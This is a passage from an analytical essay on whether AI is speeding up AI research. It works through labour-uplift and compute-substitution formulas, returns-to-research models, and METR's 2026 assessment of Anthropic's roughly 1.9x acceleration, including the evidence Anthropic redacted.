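If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, an hour of work takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 hours, an uplift of 3.6x. Making the same 80% a hundred times faster raises the uplift only to 4.8x. The uplift never reaches 5x, because the other 20% still takes 12 minutes of each original hour. The formula $1/(1-f)$ in METR's simpler model is the limiting case in which automated work takes people no time.

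Averages across a company's staff can hide these bottlenecks. Suppose half the staff work 16 times as fast with AI and the other half no faster. The geometric mean is 4x, the same as in Anthropic's survey. But if every project spent half its time with each group before AI, it now finishes only 1.9 times as fast. Critics of the survey figure raised this problem, and others replied that a company would move people to whichever step was slowing the rest. That would help, but probably not immediately, and some work is hard to hand over.

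The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But they can do more of the tasks that AI has sped up, for example by coding five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to try. This can raise the uplift above what the formula gives.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, which starts from the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor, depends on this change in the mix of work. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't helped with the other half. He then combines the two kinds of work with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics in which doubling one input always raises output by the same percentage:

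$$U = 8^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The bottleneck formula can't account for eight times as much code. If half the work is sped up, the formula gives an uplift of at most 2x, and if the mix of work is fixed, code can't grow faster than everything else. If the extra code is as useful as the old code, researchers must have shifted towards using more code.

Nobody knows how well extra code can make up for a lack of other research work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is 0 for a fixed mix and 1 for Cobb–Douglas. Kwa finds that $\sigma$ hardly affects his answer. Solving his equations for three values shows why:

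| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

The worse code is as a substitute for other work, the less time researchers spend on it, and the more AI must have sped up coding for them to produce eight times as much code. The effects of spending less time on coding and of a larger speed-up nearly cancel.

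The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters more. If it was 30% instead of 50%, the Cobb–Douglas uplift falls to 1.9x.

The argument also depends on how well lines of code measure useful work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8, near the middle of that range, reduces the uplift to 2.1x. One of Kwa's colleagues at METR suggested that much of the new code may also be nearly worthless, leaving perhaps 2.5 times as much useful code as before. The same formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x. Other critics noted that a lot of the new code probably goes into products, which may earn money without improving the next model.

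Kwa replies that code per contributor was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI probably didn't become three times as wordy in six months. But this argument does less to answer the worry about worthless code, because people write more code they barely need when it's easier to write. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. An estimate nearer 2x seems safer, although his calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, and including that would raise the figure.

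### Adding computing power

AI researchers test most ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If researchers get faster and computing power stays the same, they will spend more of their time waiting for results.

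The simplest way to include this is another Cobb–Douglas function, with labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$:

$$\text{research output} = L^{a}\,C^{1-a}$$

The labour exponent $a$ determines how much a labour uplift speeds up software progress when computing power doesn't change. With $a = 0.5$, a labour uplift of 3.6x makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast, because $3.6^{0.5}$ is about 1.9.

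Software is only one source of AI progress, and training runs would keep growing at their old rate. As in Davidson's framework, the growth rates of the two add. If software accounts for half of all progress, the total pace is

$$0.5 \times 1.9 + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 1.4$$

So in this illustrative chain, AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast, but overall progress becomes only 1.4 times as fast. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

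| Assumption changed | Labour uplift | Software progress | Total pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6x | 1.9x | 1.44x |
| AI speeds up 60% of the work | 2.2x | 1.5x | 1.24x |
| AI speeds up 90% of the work | 5.3x | 2.3x | 1.65x |
| Speed-up of 3x instead of 10x | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.23x |
| Speed-up of 100x instead of 10x | 4.8x | 2.2x | 1.60x |
| Labour exponent 0.2 | 3.6x | 1.3x | 1.14x |
| Labour exponent 0.8 | 3.6x | 2.8x | 1.88x |
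| Software is 42% of progress | 3.6x | 1.9x | 1.37x |
| Software is 63% of progress | 3.6x | 1.9x | 1.56x |

The two software shares come from published growth rates. In METR's simpler model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so software accounts for 63% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite threefold growth for software and four- to fivefold growth for training computation, which puts software's share at about 42%.

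The labour exponent matters most over the ranges in the table and is also the hardest to measure. Spending offers some evidence, because if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. An exponent of a third gives a total pace of 1.26x. But budget shares reflect only what companies believe each input is worth, and they are weak evidence about a change as large as a 3.6x uplift.

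### Whether labour can replace computing power

Like METR's simpler model, Cobb–Douglas sets no limit on how much extra labour can achieve. If labour and computing power are complements, as in the AI Futures Model, extra researchers eventually become almost useless without more computing power. A simple function with this property, which gives the two inputs equal weight at the start, is

$$\text{research output} = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/C}$$

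With $C$ fixed at 1, a labour uplift of 3.6x raises output to 1.6x, compared with 1.9x under Cobb–Douglas. A hundredfold increase in labour raises it to just under 2x, compared with 10x. The choice of function therefore has a modest effect on the estimated pace of progress in 2026, but it largely determines the forecast if AI supplies the equivalent of millions of researchers.

There is little evidence on how well labour can replace computing power. In 2025 two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that software alone couldn't drive an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether that condition holds. A small experiment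 may be a poor guide to what works in a very large model, though researchers already extrapolate successfully from tiny models and may get better at it.

Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, so having many more could speed it up a lot. That conclusion doesn't follow if the inputs are complements. In the function above, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output to 0.18 times its original level, but multiplying labour by ten raises it only to 1.8 times.

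Automated AI researchers also run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, but it can't keep growing at that rate for much longer without displacing experiments.

Companies could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling either alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, researchers and computing power would be complements.

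### What a 4x uplift would mean at Anthropic

When Anthropic reported its staff's 4x productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, it also said that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40x.

Critics objected to both the survey figure and this conversion. They first asked what 4x meant. It could mean that AI is as useful as giving each employee four hours for every hour they now work. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth less because larger teams duplicate work and are harder to coordinate. Or it could be only the speedup on present tasks, which METR suspects is what Anthropic's staff reported.

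One detailed critique interprets 4x in terms of extra hours, finds it very unlikely, and guesses that the real figure is about 1.55x. It also estimates that a real uplift of about 5x would be enough to double the pace of progress, and that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt with a labour exponent of 0.55 and gets a requirement of 3.5x, but this is for doubling the speed of R&D, not of all AI progress. The illustrative chain above would need 9x.

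Writing the pace of progress as $U^k$ makes these conversions easier to compare, with $k$ chosen for each source so that its required uplift gives a pace of 2x.

| Source of the conversion | Uplift needed for 2x | $k$ | Pace at an uplift of 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40x | 0.19 | 1.3x |
| AI Futures model, according to the critic | 8x | 0.33 | 1.6x |
| The critic's own guess | 5x | 0.43 | 1.8x |
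| Kwa, using Greenblatt's formula (R&D only) | 3.5x | 0.55 | 2.1x |

Anthropic and its critic disagree much less about the pace of progress than about the uplift. Anthropic's conversion turns its 4x uplift into a pace of 1.3x, and the critic's conversion turns the critic's 1.55x uplift into 1.2x. In February 2026, two months before the survey figure came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%.

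Anthropic's high survey answers and its cautious conversion may therefore be two errors that roughly cancel. A forecaster who takes the 4x survey figure from Anthropic and the conversion from Kwa gets 2.1x, which neither Anthropic nor Kwa believes. It is safer to take both numbers from the same source, or to correct the survey figure before converting it.

### Whether the gain compounds

A one-off increase in research output speeds up software progress only for a while, because further improvements get harder to find. The usual equation is

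$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

$S$ is software efficiency and $\beta$ is the difficulty exponent, both as in METR's simpler model. $R$ is research input, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly progress responds to an increase in $R$ at any one time.

Suppose that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and that research input and software efficiency each triple every year. If AI then makes research input 1.9 times as large as it would have been, software progress immediately becomes 1.9 times as fast as before. A year later, with the same uplift, it is only 1.2 times as fast. Software's lead over where it would have been without the uplift eventually levels off at about seven months. To keep progress 1.9 times as fast, AI's contribution has to keep rising.

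Full automation could bring this about if the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are high enough. The condition is easiest to derive with $\lambda = 1$:

1. Software efficiency doubles $r$ times for each doubling of cumulative research, so one doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$.
2. Each doubling of software therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before.
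3. The automated workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, so it is twice as large for each new doubling.
4. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

If $r$ is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

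| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 4 months |

(The earlier ratio of 0.7 for $r = 1.5$ was for doublings of cumulative research. For doublings of software, the ratio at $r = 1.5$ is 0.79.)

Chan and colleagues get faster acceleration than this. They average estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. Each doubling then takes 0.76 times as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while most models assume that progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ is still about 1.39, progress takes almost two years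 to become ten times as fast.

The estimates of $r$ are too uncertain to show whether it is above 1. Their 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7, and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have needed bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

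### Compounding before full automation

The loop is much weaker while people still do part of the work. In the example where AI speeds up 80% of research work tenfold, what used to take an hour now takes 0.28 hours, and the work AI has sped up accounts for 0.08 of those, or 29%. Making the AI 1% faster therefore raises the labour uplift by only 0.29%. Greater AI speed alone would sustain acceleration only if $r$ exceeded 3.5. Extending AI from 80% to 90% of the work helps far more, raising the uplift from 3.6x to 5.3x.

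*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models these two kinds of improvement separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually hold up the rest of the research, while improving capability alone forces the company to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

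Acceleration without growth in computing power or staff therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and his result depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Sustained acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

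These odds depend partly on how well the tasks AI can do substitute for those it can't. With a fixed mix of work, automating 80% of tasks gives an uplift of at most 5x. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 62x. He also leaves out computing power for experiments, so 49% is best read as the chance that the labour side of the loop is strong enough. The chance of a software explosion should be lower unless experiments turn out not to be a constraint.

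### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held constant. They break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

$$\underbrace{\text{research} \to \text{software}}_{1} \;\times\; \underbrace{\text{AI capability} \to \text{research}}_{e} \;\times\; \underbrace{\text{software} \to \text{AI capability}}_{6.5} \;>\; 1$$

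The link from research to software has a strength of 1 because software efficiency and research effort are both assumed to have been tripling every year. The figure of 6.5 comes from the relation between training computation and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

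They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of how much uplift has grown per ECI point so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials had not clearly shown any uplift. If uplift has since risen from 1x (no uplift) to the 4x in Anthropic's survey, it has grown by 9% per point. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

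The 9% is probably too high as a measure of research effort, because the survey overstates uplift and labour is only one input to research. With a labour exponent of 0.5, even a true 4x uplift would give about 4% per point. But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% but still above the 4%.

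An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift had reached 2x by the twelfth point and doubled again over the last four, it would have grown by 19% per point over those four. Surveys that asked the same questions about uplift for several successive models would show such a change better than a single figure of 4x.

Feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining AI progress can still make that progress noticeably faster. If each 1% improvement in software leads to another $k$%, which leads to another $k^2$%, and so on, the total is $1/(1-k)$ times the original gain. At 9% per ECI point, $k$ is about 0.56 and the multiplier is 2.3. At 4% per point, $k$ is about 0.28 and the multiplier is 1.4.

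The loop may also strengthen for a time and then weaken. AI is likely to help most with the parts of software that are easiest to test, and some of these have little room to improve. If the code that runs a company's chips is 50% efficient, even a perfect AI programmer can only double its speed. METR found signs of such a limit when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. With people doing the work, each 1% of speed-up cost about $2,500. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. A single run on one task is weak evidence about later models.

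### Chips, money and the time between models

The 15% threshold covers only feedback through software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two wider effects: progress in one field of research helps others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Its simple simulation, based on trends in AI, assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. In this simulation, growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. The paper finds that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

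The two papers' results are compatible, and Basil Halperin is an author of both. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial automation of 2026 is enough with computing power held fixed. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research no longer needs people, and they let chips and investment respond. Their six years begin when software research is fully automated, not in 2026, so a forecast also needs an estimate of when that will happen.

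Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself after AI research is automated: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing technology, and 80% for producing more chips. These odds aren't independent of the simulation, because the piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the simulation's four authors. The loops that are more likely to keep going are also slower, because chip factories take years to build. Software improvements could drive a few years of rapid progress before the extra chips arrived, or they could run out while the factories were still being built.

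Software has delays of its own. With $r = 1.2$ and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to 41 months, at which point software efficiency becomes infinite in the equation. But a company that needed three months to train each new model could produce only 13 models in that time, each a finite improvement on the last. Chan and colleagues suggest some ways around this, such as repeatedly improving a model after its initial training or using more efficient methods to shorten the training run, but they don't know how much these can help.

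Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can shorten the time between rounds of improvement indefinitely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better training method takes months and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. He considers it plausible that progress will accelerate as AI replaces the slow human steps, then settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate once the remaining steps can't get any shorter, and level off as improvements run out. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would fit the early part of this path, but also a path on which the acceleration continued for much longer.

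## Testing whether AI progress has sped up

Estimating the pace of progress from labour uplift requires many assumptions about computing power and the returns to research. A more direct method is to graph the capabilities of AI companies' models over time. The graph should get steeper if the companies are making progress faster than they used to.

An analyst can test this by choosing a break date, fitting a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and dividing the second slope by the first. In symbols, the two joined lines are

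$$A(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

where $A$ is the score on a capabilities index, $t_0$ is the break date, $b$ is the slope before it and $c$ is the change in slope. The pace of progress since the break is $(b+c)/b$. If scores used to rise by 14 points a year and now rise by 21, the pace is 1.5x.

To explain a change in slope, the analyst needs other evidence, such as how much computing power the company used and how many people it hired.

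### A jump or a steeper line

Anthropic applied this method to its own models in the spring of 2026, using the AECI, its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had risen by about 13.6 points a year, an estimate based on eight models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about one point above the trend.

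A single high score could be the start of a steeper trend or a one-off jump, and it's hard to tell which within a year. Suppose every later frontier model had stayed 5.8 points above the old trend line, as Mythos Preview was. Anthropic's best score would then have risen by 19.4 points in the year that included the jump, which looks like a pace of 1.4x, and the pace would have returned to 1x the next year. For a year's progress to look like 1.9x, Anthropic's lead over the old line would have had to reach about 12 points, twice Mythos Preview's lead.

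Epoch AI used a different test in its April 2026 study of four capability measures. It fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. This reduces the risk of fitting a bend to a few scores that were high by chance, because a curve that bends in the wrong place will usually predict badly. But the test needs a lot of data, and there is still little for 2026.

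### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better data for its assessment of Anthropic, which it published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff studied internal benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and spending on AI agents over time. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

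The data covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models' scores rule out the idea that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which someone could argue from the released models alone.

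METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, so chance variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. But it doesn't account for the possibility that the AECI is the wrong measure or that October 2025 is the wrong break date.

Overall, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Some of their colleagues disagreed.

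Before seeing the evidence, METR had reason to expect a smaller change. Improvements get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow a lot. METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. AI labour was an obvious candidate for this other input. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

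This is partly an argument by elimination. Even if faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speedup, more researchers, more computing power for experiments, better data or a lucky run of ideas could have. METR had data on several of these, including headcount, so its conclusion deserves more trust than an outsider's guess from the graph alone. But it still had to judge what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, which it couldn't have observed even with full access.

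METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that looked likely to stop further progress within a year, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly sped up work by helping people. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although the researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

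### Anthropic's changing estimates

Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. In its August risk report, it said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

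Both versions of the report could be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably assume 1.3x or 1.5x, and a forecast based on either number would predict much slower progress than one based on 1.97x. The Utah news site KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

METR published a companion review of the August report on the same day as its assessment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Models can cross such a threshold before they become dangerous, because it is meant to give advance warning.

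In September, before finishing this work, METR (2026) examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the development of Claude Opus 5.5. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in its documentation for a Haiku model, which is smaller.

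The rise from 1.5x to 1.7x to 1.9x within weeks does not show that progress accelerated sharply. The first figure was a lower limit, and Mowshowitz attributes the rise from 1.7x to 1.9x to the addition of more internal models. When the trend after the break covers only a year, a few new models can change its slope considerably even if the underlying pace is steady.

### From 1.9x to 1.7x

METR's published summary attributes a majority of the current acceleration to AI, and forecasters have used its rougher guess of about 80%. A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old one, so the AI-attributable pace is

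$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72,$$

or about 1.7x. The other 20% adds 0.18, so Anthropic would have had a pace of about 1.2x without the growth in AI's contribution.

The result depends on both inputs:

| Total pace | AI causes 50% of the rise | AI causes 80% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x | 1.20x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2.00x | 2.60x |

The formula assumes that the effects of the causes are additive. If they multiply instead, the AI-attributable pace is $1.9^{0.8}$, or 1.67x, which is close enough to the additive result that the choice hardly matters.

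A bigger problem is that the 1.9x is an average since October 2025, while the 80% applies only to October 2026, and METR thinks AI's contribution grew over the year. Amodei's February estimate of a 15–20% speed-up gives a rough idea of how much, because it implies that AI was then adding at most about 0.2 to the pace. If AI's contribution was 0.2 until February and then rose evenly to 0.72 in October, it averaged about 0.4 over the year.

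Other causes must then have added an average of about 0.5, since the total rise was 0.9. But in the 1.7x calculation they add only 0.18 in October. Those causes may have faded by then, as the effect of a one-off improvement in training methods might, the current pace may have been higher than 1.9x, or Amodei's estimate may have been too low. The 1.7x is therefore a reasonable estimate of AI's contribution in October 2026, but it is probably too high as an average for the whole year. It also isn't a comparison with a world without AI, since the old pace already includes the help AI gave before October 2025.

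METR considered the interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. This is weak evidence of a doubling, because the same uplift figure can imply very different paces depending on how it is converted. The informal polls gave a labour uplift of 12x, which implies a pace of 1.6x under Anthropic's conversion, in which a 40x uplift doubles the pace, and 3.9x under the formula Kwa uses, which covers only R&D.

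### How much could be an artefact

The break date is the most obvious choice to question. If progress has been speeding up gradually for years, comparing two straight lines will show a faster pace after almost any date, even one when nothing happened. An analyst who tries several dates and reports the one with the greatest contrast will also exaggerate the change. October 2025 is somewhat justified because it came shortly before the coding agents that changed many programmers' opinions that winter. Secondhand accounts of METR's assessment give a range of 1.1x to 2.9x under other analysis choices. If the low end is right, the case for a large acceleration depends heavily on those choices.

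The estimated pace also depends on the newest model's score. At the slope Anthropic measured in the spring, a pace of 1.9x means a rise of about 26 points in a year. If the newest model's true score were three points lower, the rise would be 23 points and the pace about 1.7x. Analysts also need to date all models the same way. For example, a company might release each model three months after training ends. If an analyst used release dates for the old models but the end of training for the new, unreleased ones, the company would seem to have made 15 months of progress in a year, a pace of 1.25x, even if nothing had sped up.

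A slow baseline would have a similar effect. METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low, and it lists reasons for the low growth. If Anthropic would normally have improved 20% faster in those years, its progress since October 2025 amounts to a speedup of 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6x. The length of the baseline can also change the estimate. A company whose score rises by 10 points in one year, 14 in the next and 22 in the third has sped up 1.8x compared with the average of the first two years, but only 1.6x compared with the second.

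#### Tasks with checkable answers

The AECI measures performance on tasks that are easy to mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier ones. AI companies can train models on gradable tasks much more easily, so a faster rise on these tasks need not mean that models are getting better at everything twice as fast. If half of what matters for research consists of messy tasks on which AI is improving at the old rate, the overall pace is

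$$0.5 \times 1.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.45.$$

Naam's finding that highly reliable work at OpenAI has grown slowly is one reason to take this seriously. But METR also saw evidence that AECI growth had sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects, so an index of checkable tasks could be wrong in either direction. METR adds that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. If so, the average since October 2025 is already below the current rate.

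#### The public index

The strongest reason to doubt that progress has sped up, at least across the field as a whole, is that the slope of Epoch AI's public index hasn't doubled. The best score on the index was rising by 15.5 points a year at the end of 2025. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate from October 2025, it would have reached about 180 by September 2026.

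Public scores lag behind internal ones, and this can hide an acceleration if the lag gets longer. Suppose companies release models two months after training them at the start of a year, but five months after training them by the end. The public then sees only nine months of progress that year. If the pace rose to 1.9x at the start of the year, two of those months come from before the change and seven from after, so the public index rises at only about 1.3x the old pace. This could account for some, but not all, of the missing points.

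Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and the slope has been fairly steady since. That speedup evidently didn't lead to continued acceleration. Anthropic's rise could turn out the same way, although AI was doing much less of the research in 2024, so the feedback from better models to faster research was presumably weaker.

#### One company and the field

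Anthropic may have improved faster than its competitors. A company that starts behind can catch up quickly by copying others' ideas, without speeding up progress at the frontier. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and according to secondhand accounts, the speedup is about 1.4x when models from all developers are included. If AI again accounts for 80% of the speedup, the pace attributable to AI would be about 1.3x for the field instead of 1.7x.

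The combined growth of several companies can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. A capabilities index that follows the best model can change slope in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

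The right figure depends on the milestone. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder only has to exist at the leading company, so Anthropic's pace is relevant if Anthropic leads or is close to leading. A forecast of when several companies will have such a system, or of how quickly AI overall will improve, should use something closer to the all-developer figure. Applying 1.7x to the whole field assumes that Anthropic's competitors have sped up as much, and the public index gives little support for that.

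### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but it couldn't always describe that evidence.

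METR acknowledges that this leaves the public relying on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders can use the published results to question the break date and the baseline, but they have much less evidence for checking how much of the acceleration AI caused. The 80% therefore deserves less confidence than the 1.9x.

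The redactions could make the published case look either weaker or stronger than the full one. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Details of what has sped up its research are that kind of information, so the published version may leave out some of the best evidence for acceleration. But readers can't assume that all the redacted material supports acceleration, since METR found it ambiguous.

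METR's independence is some protection. It doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access to their models. Its change of mind is also informative, because its staff had not expected to find a large acceleration. But two Anthropic employees collected data and did analysis for the project, and METR met with them often. They were probably the people best able to help, but they also contributed to the evidence that METR was judging.

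Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published its assessment, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

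Both reasons are plausible, but they don't justify every redaction. A recipe for training models more efficiently could help a competitor, but a range of estimates for how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI seems much less useful to competitors and would help outsiders a great deal. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was still weighing what to publish. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its pace of progress and of where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. That report would be most useful if it explained how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from other causes of progress.

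METR has since published its own capability evaluations of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The evaluations are useful evidence from outside Anthropic's internal data, but they aren't an independent check on the unreleased models behind the 1.9x, because they also come from METR and cover only public models.

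A separate agreement may reduce the redaction problem. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Those redactions can still cover some details of model architecture, so part of the evidence about why Anthropic's models are improving faster could remain secret.

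## Revising a forecast on new evidence

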